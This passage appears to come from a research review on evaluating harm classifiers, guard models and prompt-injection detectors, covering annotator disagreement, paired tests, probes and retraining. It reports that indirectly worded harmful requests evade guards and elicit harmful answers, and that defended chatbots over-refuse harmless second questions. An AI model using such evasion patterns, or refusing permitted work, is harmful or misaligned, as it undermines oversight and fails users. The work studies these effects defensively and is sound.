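3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each text is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose two raters call a text harmful and a third calls it harmless. The first two each flag 60% of harmful texts and 40% of harmless ones, so each of their votes multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The third flags 90% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones, so a "harmless" vote multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Starting from even odds, the result is 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.105 = 0.24, a 19% probability of harm, because the reliable rater's vote outweighs the other two.

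*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this method for combining labels from several language models with different biases. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which allows for difficult texts:

chance that a rater is right = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−ability of the rater × ease of the text))

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a text with an ease of 1, but only 50% on a text with an ease of 0. The model can therefore attribute a split vote to a difficult text rather than to poor raters, but it still assumes that each text has a right answer.

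If raters have different standards, the Dawid-Skene method can produce probabilities that are far too close to 0 or 1. Suppose 100 raters each flag 70% of harmful texts and 30% of harmless ones, and they split 45 to 55 on a text. Each vote changes the odds by a factor of 2.33, so the ten extra votes for "harmless" lead the method to assign a 99.98% probability that the text is harmless. This is too high because the method treats the votes as independent evidence, and the votes of raters who share a belief are not independent. A naive Bayes filter makes the same kind of error when it counts "rat" and "poison" as separate evidence.

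Kohli ran the method on both DICES sets. It gave one label a probability above 99% for 92% of conversations in the larger set and 98% in the smaller one. For one of the two labels, it estimated that raters were right only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to chance. Kohli identifies that label as "safe", which is hard to reconcile with the smaller set, where 60% of ratings were "safe". The method is overconfident whichever label it was. Kohli concedes that someone who believes each conversation has a single true label could say the method worked as intended.

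Item response models, which come from educational testing, place each text on a scale instead of in one of two classes. The simplest is the Rasch model:

log-odds that a rater calls a text harmful = severity of the text − tolerance of the rater

If a text has a severity of 1, a strict rater with a tolerance of −0.5 calls it harmful 82% of the time, and a lenient rater with a tolerance of 2 does so 27% of the time. A faceted Rasch model adds further terms, for example for each question on the rating form. Kennedy and colleagues used this approach in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020). Unlike a vote, the model can correct for a pool with unusually many strict or lenient raters.

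The correction would work for the joke if group B were stricter about everything. But the Rasch model assumes that all raters would rank texts in the same order of severity, and the participants in the study by Sap and colleagues ranked them differently. A single tolerance cannot describe a rater who is lenient about racism and strict about swearing. An analyst can notice that such a rater's answers fit the model badly, but must then decide whether to exclude the rater or abandon the single scale.

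### Predicting the disagreement

*Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) contrasts methods that assume each item has a single true label with label distribution learning, which treats the spread of annotators' answers as the truth to predict. If 30% of annotators call a text harmful, the classifier is trained to output a score of 0.3, a target known as a soft label.

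Kohli tested soft labels on the larger DICES set by checking whether a classifier was least certain about the conversations on which raters disagreed most. When the classifier was trained on majority labels, the correlation between its uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.44. The correlation rose to 0.65 with soft labels from three ratings per conversation and to 0.77 with 58 ratings. Builders who already collect three ratings could therefore benefit from keeping all of them. On a different language task, soft labels did not significantly improve agreement with the majority vote. They are more useful for finding contested texts, which an operator could send to human reviewers.

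A soft label still combines the groups' ratings. Davani and colleagues trained one shared network with a separate output for each rater. Aroyo and colleagues report that this improved hate speech detection. Jury learning, from Gordon and colleagues, also models individual raters and lets the operator choose whose predicted votes count, so a jury from group A would pass the joke that a jury from group B would flag.

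These models assume that each rater has a stable standard and has rated enough texts to reveal it, though they do not assume a single true label. An operator who cannot collect enough ratings from each person could model demographic groups instead. However, Li and colleagues found that rater characteristics had only a small effect, which suggests that most differences are between raters in the same group.

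### Is disagreement error or information?

Some researchers and developers see disagreement mainly as error that clearer guidelines and better quality checks should remove. Operators need consistent decisions to enforce a policy, and users can reasonably expect similar posts to be treated the same way. The studies partly support this view. Aroyo and colleagues rejected 15% of the raters in their smaller set for poor work, and Oesterling and colleagues found that other raters had judged the wrong part of the conversation. In the 2019 dialect study, raters who knew a tweet's likely dialect called it offensive less often, so missing information also explains some of the variation.

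Others, including Plank, Basile, and Aroyo and Welty, argue that disagreement often carries information about ambiguous texts or differing standards. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement on a language task persists as researchers collect more ratings. Persistence alone is weak evidence for this view, because raters who make random errors at a constant rate would also keep disagreeing. The correlations with beliefs are stronger evidence, since random errors would not depend on a rater's politics. Random errors also cannot explain why a person's past ratings predict their later ones better than the average rating does.

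Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to estimate how much of each is present. They divide a rater's error into the difficulty of the text, the rater's stable tendencies, and momentary lapses such as tiredness. Having people rate the same texts twice helps to separate the last two, because only a stable tendency should recur. A second version of their model lets the true label differ from rater to rater, and they compare how well the two versions fit. They tested the approach on judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and it has yet to be tried on harm labels.

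Clearer guidelines can raise agreement among raters without changing their opinions. If the DICES guidelines had defined changing the subject as always safe, more raters would have given the same answer. A company can write such rules for its own policy, but the resulting score measures compliance with that policy rather than what people in general consider harmful.

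## Tests on paired texts

A classifier may learn to predict harm labels from a feature that none of the annotators cared about, even when they agree that a text is harmful. To find out which features affect a score, researchers change only one part of a text and compare the classifier's scores for the two versions.

The questions "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" share a verb, but the first is from a programmer who wants to stop a stuck program and the second is a request for help with a murder. The table gives four invented pairs of scores, with a likely explanation for each at a threshold of 0.5.

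| Python process | Neighbour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | The object of the verb affects the score, as it should |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | The word "kill" is enough for a flag |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | The classifier misses a plain request for harm, perhaps because it is phrased as a question |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Something unrelated to harm, such as technical vocabulary, raises the score |

Even the first result leaves some doubt, because the Python question is a stock example that the classifier may have seen in training. The classifier may also have learned that "Python" goes with harmless texts. Replacing "Python process" with "frozen spreadsheet" tests whether the low score depends on that familiar phrase. Replacing "kill" with "stop" keeps the question harmless, so any drop in the score measures the effect of the verb. Researchers also need many pairs of the same kind, because a single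 sentence may have quirks.

Harmless texts give clearer evidence of shortcuts than harmful ones. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, a small guard model that also marks the words behind each flag. Masking the three words that LEG had marked most confidently lowered one version's F1 score from 87.8 to 37.8 on prompts from the AEGIS2.0 dataset. The marked words clearly affect the verdict, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. With "kill" masked, the question about the neighbour no longer mentions a murder, so a lower harm score is correct. In the Python question, the right label is "harmless" with or without "kill", so a large change in the harm score is a mistake.

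### Early tests for toxicity and hate speech

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2019) tests toxicity classifiers by replacing one identity word in a sentence with another. It reports that classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as not toxic. It measures the average size of the change in score across replacements. If a sentence scores 0.8 with its original word and 0.2 and 0.3 with two replacements, the changes are 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.55.

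The measure works only if the swap leaves the correct label unchanged. "That's so gay" is an insult, while "That's so straight" is just odd, so a classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues recognised this problem. Because of it, somebody has to judge which sentences allow a fair swap.

*HateCheck* (2021), by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, covers many more kinds of change. It has 3,728 short test posts in 29 groups, and each group tests one ability. Eighteen groups contain hateful posts and eleven contain harmless posts, many of which closely resemble the hateful ones.

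| What the posts test | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | Attacks that use a slur | Members of a group reclaim a slur |
| Swearing | Swear words in an attack on a group | Swear words with no such target |
| Negation | A statement that a group deserves no respect | A statement that nobody should hate the group |
| Identity words | Insults and threats against a group | Neutral or friendly remarks about it |
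| Counter-speech | None | Posts that quote hate in order to condemn it |
| Other targets | None | Abuse of objects, individuals or professions |
| Spelling | Attacks with altered letters or missing spaces | None |

A single F1 score can hide a failure that affects only one of these groups. Röttger and colleagues found that classifiers, including Perspective API, often flagged counter-speech. An operator who relied on such a classifier could remove posts by people who object to hate speech.

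### Harmless prompts that contain harm words

In 2024 Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published *XSTest*, a similar set for chatbots. It has 250 harmless prompts, 25 of each of ten types, and 200 harmful counterparts. Most of the harmless ones contain words that suggest harm. Some use a word with two meanings, as in the Python question, while others use a figure of speech or ask about a historical event. The original test measured whether chatbots refuse harmless requests, and developers now use the same prompts to test guard models.

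Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, report a false positive rate of 4.8% for their guard model, ARBITER. ARBITER writes the best case for an innocent reading of the prompt, then the best case for a harmful reading, and compares the two before giving a verdict. This takes about ten times as long per prompt as a version without reasoning.

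The next table compares ARBITER with LEG and two of Meta's guards. Where the papers report only precision, recall or F1, the counts are calculated from those scores and the totals of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts.

| Guard model | Training data | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG (large) | WildGuardMix | 4 (1.6%) | 177 (88.5%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta's own | 8 (3.2%) | 160 (80.0%) |
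| ARBITER | WildGuardMix | 12 (4.8%) | 194 (97.0%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's own | 17 (6.8%) | 155 (77.5%) |
| LEG (large) | ToxicChat | 28 (11.2%) | 143 (71.5%) |
| LEG (large) | AEGIS2.0 | 55 (22.0%) | 163 (81.5%) |
| LEG (base) | AEGIS2.0 | 100 (40.0%) | 180 (90.0%) |

Several current guards pass most of these prompts, so they do more than look for words such as "kill". But results depend heavily on the training data. The same LEG model flags 4 harmless prompts when trained on WildGuardMix and 55 when trained on AEGIS2.0. A guard can also have a low false positive rate because it flags few prompts of any kind. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags 4 fewer harmless prompts than ARBITER but misses 34 more harmful ones.

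A low false positive rate on XSTest may not hold on other texts. The version of ARBITER with a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest has a rate of 6.2% on the WildGuardMix test set and 38.5% on the AEGIS2.0 test set. Different definitions of harm may explain part of the 38.5%, since ARBITER's rate on AEGIS2.0 falls to 13.5% when the training data also comes from AEGIS2.0. An operator whose policy differs from a guard's training labels could see a similar rise in false positives.

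### Are the "safe" labels right?

XSTest is small because people wrote its prompts by hand. For *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues automated the work. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them so that they only sounded harmful, and a panel of language models voted on which rewritten prompts were safe to answer. This produced about 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading chatbots had refused.

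A "safe" label in OR-Bench means that a panel of models classified the prompt as safe. A reasonable person might call a detailed question about how smugglers avoid customs checks harmful, since it could come from a novelist or a smuggler. A policy against any query that raises a dangerous topic would require flagging many of the prompts that OR-Bench labels safe.

Choosing prompts that chatbots refused can also concentrate labelling mistakes in the hard subset. Suppose the panel wrongly labels 1,600 of the 80,000 prompts (2%) as harmless. If chatbots refuse half of those and 1% of the other 78,400, the subset will contain 800 harmful prompts and 784 harmless ones. About half of the subset would then be mislabelled, compared with 2% of the full set. These figures are invented, but the effect appears whenever chatbots refuse mislabelled prompts more often than harmless ones.

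Such mistakes matter for the audit of guard-model data by Tasawong and colleagues, in which WildGuard had a precision of 39.9% on OR-Bench. If a quarter of the flags counted as false were actually correct, its precision would be 55%. That would still leave many false flags but narrow the gap between OR-Bench and other benchmarks. Developers who train a guard on OR-Bench prompts would pass any labelling mistakes on to the guard.

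Other test builders have tried to deal with the doubtful cases. PHTest, a similar set from 2024, has a separate label for controversial prompts. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) combined PHTest with prompts from another public dataset. They removed the openly harmful examples from that second dataset and checked the rest by hand. Hand-checking catches obvious mistakes, but the checkers still apply their own standard of harm. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose guard is among those they compare.

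### Detectors of prompt attacks

A prompt attack, or prompt injection, is an instruction meant to make a chatbot disregard its operator's rules. An attacker may type it directly or hide it in a web page that the chatbot reads. Classifiers that detect these attacks learn from labelled examples, as harm classifiers do, and can pick up the same kinds of shortcut.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two kinds of defence on harmless text. StruQ and SecAlign train the chatbot itself to resist attacks, while the others are separate classifiers that screen the prompt before it reaches the chatbot.

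Li and colleagues first tested the effect of a question's position in the prompt. In training examples for these defences, the attack often comes late in the prompt. They put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and counted how often the chatbot refused each. The table shows the results for MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects.

| Chatbot and defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
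|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The content of the questions cannot explain a difference this large. The defences are meant to make a chatbot ignore instructions that appear after the real task, and the chatbot has learned a rule about order. That rule separates users from attackers only as long as users ask one thing at a time, and a user who pastes in two homework questions wants answers to both.

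The second test concerned trigger words, such as "override", that are common in attacks. Li and colleagues ran five detectors on a broad collection of harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts that contain trigger words. They then removed the trigger words from those 113 prompts and ran the detectors again.

| Detector | Broad collection flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts, words removed |
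|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's summary puts the effect of a single trigger word at up to 50%. That figure matches the gap between LakeraGuard's first two results, which come from different prompts. The paired comparison, in the last two columns, shows a drop of only 11 percentage points for LakeraGuard and 30 points for ProtectAI v2, about three-quarters of the gap between its results on the two collections. Deepset's detector flags most of the prompts in both versions.

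Removing the trigger words eliminated about 85% of PromptGuard 2's flags on these prompts and 56% of ProtectAI v2's, but less than 20% of the flags from each of the other three detectors. LakeraGuard may have kept flagging prompts because they resemble attacks in other ways or because the deletions left strange sentences. Chatbots trained with StruQ or SecAlign reacted less strongly to trigger words than most of the detectors did. In three of four cases, they refused prompts with trigger words at a rate 4 to 16 percentage points higher than prompts in the broad collection. In the fourth, the refusal rate did not rise.

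Li and colleagues also claim that the defences work badly on unfamiliar topics, citing the defended chatbots' lower accuracy on exam questions. This evidence is weaker, because five of the six average accuracies they give for topics match the averages from the two-question test, so they include all the refusals of second questions. First questions give a cleaner comparison. On MMLU, Llama 3 answered 68% of them correctly without a defence, 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign. The defences therefore lower accuracy apart from any effect of position, but the researchers did not compare familiar and unfamiliar topics directly.

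### The same prompt in ten languages

A text and its translation form a pair in which almost every word differs but the meaning should be the same. If a classifier classifies the two versions differently, it may perform poorly in one of the languages, or the translation may be ambiguous or wrong.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, offer a way to separate these explanations. They gave chatbots from five companies 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, collected 1.9 million answers, and counted how often the chatbots answered safely. They did not measure how often guard models flag harmless text, though the same method could be used to do so.

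Their model extends the Rasch model, which explains a rating by the severity of a text and the tolerance of the rater:

log-odds of a safe answer = a × [(chatbot's safety in English + its shift in this language) − (prompt's difficulty in English + the language's general difficulty + this prompt's extra difficulty in this language)]

The factor a is larger for prompts that separate safer chatbots from less safe ones more sharply. If a is 1, the chatbot's safety is 2, and every other term is 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is 88%. In a language with a general difficulty of 0.5, the chance falls to 82% for every such prompt. If one prompt also has an extra difficulty of 1.5 in that language, the chance falls to 50% for that prompt alone.

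A general weakness in a language should affect all prompts, while a badly worded translation should affect only one. The answers alone do not determine how much difficulty is general and how much is specific to each prompt, because adding 1 to the general difficulty and subtracting 1 from every prompt's extra difficulty would produce the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and assumed that their extra difficulty was close to zero, and that most of the other prompts had little extra difficulty.

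Their results differ from the common view that chatbots are less safe in languages with little training data. Of 61 combinations of chatbot and settings, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 that used Grok, a chatbot from xAI. Misunderstood requests, which could make a chatbot look safe by leading to harmless answers, were too rare to explain the difference. Only 2.2% of the Grok answers that the researchers checked showed misunderstanding.

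A large extra difficulty for one prompt is a reason to inspect it but does not identify the cause. Measured translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in extra difficulty, although a few severe mistranslations stood out. Native speakers also found accurately translated prompts whose subject has a different meaning in their culture. A guard model's developer could fit the same equation to false flags on translated harmless prompts, then ask native speakers to read the prompts with the largest extra difficulty.

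### The dispute over probes

The tests so far use only a classifier's inputs and outputs. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. The final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, produces 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. Since the language model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

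Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (often shortened to AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that harmless prompts tend to score higher.

Some results suggest that language models represent harmfulness clearly. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues report in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) that harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters in the activations. A small neural network trained on the final layer classified prompts with 96.7% accuracy. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a mean AUROC of about 0.97 for linear probes on different kinds of harm. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports values above 0.9,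 including on held-out data.

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. Its title describes probes as "sophisticated keyword counters". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues first observed that probes do poorly on data from new sources, then found in controlled experiments that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions. One of their methods was to have a language model rephrase a text while keeping its meaning and intent.

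A probe with no useful information left would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so an AUROC below 0.10 means that the ranking has reversed, with harmless prompts usually scoring above harmful ones. For example, suppose a probe gives 3 points for "bomb" and 1 point for "chemical", every harmful prompt contains "bomb", and every harmless one contains "chemical". The harmful prompts score 3 and the harmless ones 1, so the AUROC is 1. Removing "bomb" lowers the harmful prompts' score to 0 while the harmless ones still score 1, so the AUROC falls to 0. The test is limited because "How do I make a bomb?" may no longer be harmful without "bomb". *The Illusion of Intent* therefore also compares harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary, and reports further weaknesses there.

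Both sets of results can be correct, because a probe can do well on average over ordinary test prompts and still fail on the difficult ones. Suppose 3% of the harmless prompts in a test set contain a harm word, and the probe scores all of them above every harmful prompt. If it scores the other 97% below every harmful prompt, its AUROC is 0.97. If the harmless prompts without harm words were removed from the test set, the same probe's AUROC would be 0.

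*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) randomly splits about 100,000 synthetic prompts into training and test sets, so prompts written by the same language model appear in both. Arango and colleagues found the same weakness in tests on tweets, where tweets by the same author appeared in both sets.

Clear separation between two groups of prompts does not show which difference between them produced it. Saglam and colleagues ran the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step, and this difference of about 15 tokens was enough to separate the two groups of activations. A probe could just as easily use the difference between commands and questions that Tasawong and colleagues found in WildGuard's training data.

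Saglam and colleagues also masked specialist words in scientific abstracts and found that most pairs of subjects remained separable until the masking reached 50% to 60%. Activations therefore contain more than keywords, but the extra information in that experiment was about the topic. A probe that detects the topic of poison can still fail to distinguish a worried parent's question from a poisoner's.

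*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe on an early layer that separated two harmless collections of text from each other with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. A probe on a middle layer detected harm much better, with an AUROC of 0.933, but its threshold did not carry over to new data. The researchers set it to block about 1% of a general collection of harmless instructions, and it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark.

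*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests whether probes detect anything beyond the words in a prompt. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, its probes clearly did better than a method that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper concludes that the probes detect something beyond the words "only partly", which fits the other evidence better than either extreme.

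Some developers are trying to make probes less sensitive to single words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) addresses probes that score a text as it comes in and often flag harmless prompts that contain sensitive biological terms. Its method requires evidence from several parts of the text before it signals harm. This should reduce false alarms when a biologist uses one alarming term, but it may help less when the message is full of them.

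### Small, artificial and public test sets

Paired tests can expose a particular shortcut, but they are poor at estimating how many innocent users an operator will block. The prompts in XSTest were chosen because they are likely to cause mistakes, so a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest does not mean that a guard would flag 4.8% of harmless traffic. The rate in traffic could be far lower, since most messages contain no harm words, or it could be higher on a service for pest controllers or crime writers.

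The sets are also small. ARBITER flagged 12 of 250 harmless prompts on XSTest, but given statistical uncertainty alone, its true rate on prompts of this kind could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%. It wrongly flagged four more prompts than Llama Guard 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each of the ten types of prompt, one mistake changes the rate by four percentage points.

XSTest and OR-Bench are in English, and Islam and Surdeanu say they did not properly test LEG in other languages. HateCheck later gained versions in ten more languages. Translating XSTest directly would often fail, because programmers who speak another language may not use its word for "kill" to mean stopping a process. People who know the language have to write new pairs based on its own double meanings.

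Developers may also have trained on the test prompts or close imitations of them, since the sets are public and researchers often reprint the examples. Tasawong and colleagues found that XSTest's safe prompts have a similar mix of keywords to WildGuard's training data. LEG and ARBITER were trained on that data, so their low false positive rates on XSTest may partly result from training on similar prompts. An operator can reduce the problem by writing new pairs from harmless messages that its own guard has flagged, changing one feature at a time, and keeping the pairs private.

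## Experiments that separate wording from intent

The question about killing a Python process keeps an alarming word but changes what the writer wants. Researchers can also do the reverse, stating the same request more or less plainly. The score should then stay about the same unless it depends on wording.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) ran this experiment on several guard models, then retrained two of them to see whether they could learn not to rely on the wording.

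### One request at three levels of explicitness

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. One of the three is the original request, and a language model wrote the other two. Two language models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing, although one of these models had also done the rewriting.

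Human checks support most of this design. Two annotators each read 100 sets of three versions and judged that the request stayed the same in 97% and 100% of them. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but reproduced the full intended order in only 38% and 33% (guessing would give 17%), mostly because they often ranked the direct version above the blunt one. The contrast between the indirect version and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

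Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept that threshold for all three versions. The table shows the share of the 647 requests that each guard flagged. The last guard, from OpenAI, generates reasoning about a written policy before its verdict.

| Guard model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
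|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Each row compares the same 647 requests, so differences in topic cannot explain the increases. Length cannot explain them either, because the indirect versions are the longest and the direct ones the shortest. Wording affects the OpenAI guard least, but between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

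Harmful requests score lower when they are worded indirectly, but they usually still score higher than harmless text. WildGuard separates indirect requests from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.96, although only 54% of the indirect requests score above a strict threshold. Indirect wording affects Llama Guard 3 more, lowering its AUROC to 0.70.

Probes showed the same pattern. Karne trained two on the activations of Gemma 4 31B, a chatbot model from Google, using WildGuardMix prompts. The probes flagged 43% and 45% of the indirect versions, compared with 94% and 99% of the blunt ones. They still depended on wording, even with access to the model's activations.

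The wording also affected Gemma's responses. Karne sent it every version eight times, and it gave the requested help at least once for 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The guards flagged the requests it answered least often. Among the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 55% and 26%. A flag adds little protection when the chatbot would have refused anyway, so a guard's overall recall can overstate its usefulness.

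The answered requests might have been milder than the refused ones. Karne checked this by sorting the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards' results combined, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones in every category, though individual guards had a few exceptions.

### Should the indirect version score lower?

An operator could argue that the guards are partly right. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who send the blunt version of a request mean harm, but only 5 of every 100 who send the indirect version do, because many harmless people also write vaguely. A perfect estimate of the probability that the sender means harm would be 0.95 for the blunt version and 0.05 for the indirect one. Karne held intent fixed by starting from requests that a benchmark had labelled harmful, but this does not show who would send each version to a real service.

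The low scores are still a concern because of how Gemma answered the softened requests. It refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. Two automatic graders compared those answers with only the original request, and for 297 of the 344 (86%), both rated at least one answer harmful. Two human annotators, who also saw only the original request, judged nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

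Those answers would help a poisoner just as much whether the question was blunt or indirect. A drop in score from the blunt question to the indirect one may therefore be reasonable for an estimate of intent, but it is too large for an estimate of these answers' harm potential.

### Changing the activations but not the text

Karne next tested whether Qwen3Guard's verdict depends on explicitness inside the model. The method, called steering, changes a model's activations while it processes a text and leaves the text itself alone. It had three steps:

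1. For half of the requests, Karne recorded Qwen3Guard's activations for the indirect and blunt versions. The average difference between them gives a direction in the activations that corresponds to explicitness.
2. Karne then ran the guard on indirect requests from the other half, limited to those that Gemma had answered, and added part or all of that difference to the activations.
3. Karne counted how many of these requests the guard now flagged.

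For comparison, Karne repeated the test with three other directions. The first was the explicitness direction with its harm component, the part that separates harmful from harmless prompts, removed. The second came from 450 harmless messages in indirect and blunt versions, and the third was random. A push of 1 is the average distance between an indirect request and its blunt version.

| Size of push | Explicitness | Harm component removed | From harmless messages | Random |
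|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

A push of half the usual distance made Qwen3Guard flag 91% of requests without any change to their text, while a push of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. The direction computed from harmless messages worked nearly as well. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat bluntness itself as evidence of harm.

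Karne calls the result consistent with the other findings but does not claim it proves them. The test covers one guard and one way of changing its activations. Information about harm may also be spread over several directions, so removing one could leave some behind. Karne steered only harmful requests, so the test does not show whether the same steering would make the guard flag a harmless one.

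### Retraining on varied wording

If the guard learned to rely on bluntness, different training data might teach it not to. Karne set aside 197 of the requests for testing and retrained Qwen3Guard several times on the other 450, changing the wording of the harmful or harmless examples. After each retraining, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary messages.

The table reports four results for each training set:

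- recall on 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered
- the share of 2,000 harmless messages that the guard flagged after a rewrite into indirect wording
- the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that it flagged
- average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Recall, indirect | Indirect harmless flagged | XSTest flagged | Recall, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
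| No retraining | No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original wording | Ordinary messages | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Original wording | Ordinary messages and OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary messages | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

Varying the wording of only the harmful examples raised recall on indirect requests to 98%, but the guard also flagged 16.1% of harmless messages in indirect wording (about 320 of 2,000). According to Karne, indirect text in the training data always had the "unsafe" label, so the guard learned that indirect text is unsafe. When Karne gave the harmless examples the same three wordings, the guard flagged only about 20 of the 2,000 and still caught 89% of the indirect harmful requests.

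The guard may have learned to recognise a language model's style rather than indirectness. A language model wrote all but 14 of the 647 indirect requests, whereas users wrote the ordinary harmless messages. The rewritten harmless messages share the language model's style. Either way, the error came from a style that had appeared under only one label, and it nearly disappeared once the style appeared under both.

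Karne generalizes from this that a style becomes a shortcut when it appears under only one label in the training data. Refusals are another case, because almost all of them in WildGuardMix are labeled harmless.

The rule also explains why hard negatives, harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones, can backfire. When Karne added 1,350 OR-Bench prompts to the training set that kept the original wording, recall on indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect and close to dangerous topics, and all the added ones were labelled "safe". The training set had no indirect harmful examples, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. Labelling mistakes in OR-Bench may also have contributed to the drop.

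Adding the OR-Bench prompts to the training set with three wordings on both sides did less damage. Recall on the indirect test requests stayed at 91%, but recall on the 24 other sets fell from 55% to 44%, which cancelled the gain from retraining. A developer who tested only on requests like those in training would have missed this drop.

Words can become shortcuts in the same way as styles. Retraining on the original requests raised false flags on XSTest from 0.4% to 13.7%, because the harmful examples contained many harm words and the harmless ones contained few. Karne reduced the problem with two additions to the set with three wordings on both sides. One was another 450 harmless messages that contain harm words, again in three wordings. The other was a penalty during training for moving a harmless text's score away from the score that the original guard gave it:

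training loss for a harmless text = loss for missing the label "safe" + distance between the new and old guards' verdict probabilities

This version flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts and caught 88% of the indirect harmful requests. It was still worse on XSTest than the original guard. Replacing the ordinary harmless messages with messages containing harm words, instead of using both, made the guard give some ordinary messages scores close to 1. Holding false positives to 1% then required a threshold of 0.9995, and recall fell to 40%.

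Lowering the threshold lets the original Qwen3Guard catch more indirect requests, but it helps less than retraining on both sides. The original guard caught 68% of indirect requests when false positives were allowed on 10% of ordinary messages, while the retrained guard caught 89% at a false positive rate of 1%. Where harm is rare, an operator may need to limit that rate to 0.1%. At that limit, the original guard caught none of the indirect requests and the retrained one caught 47%.

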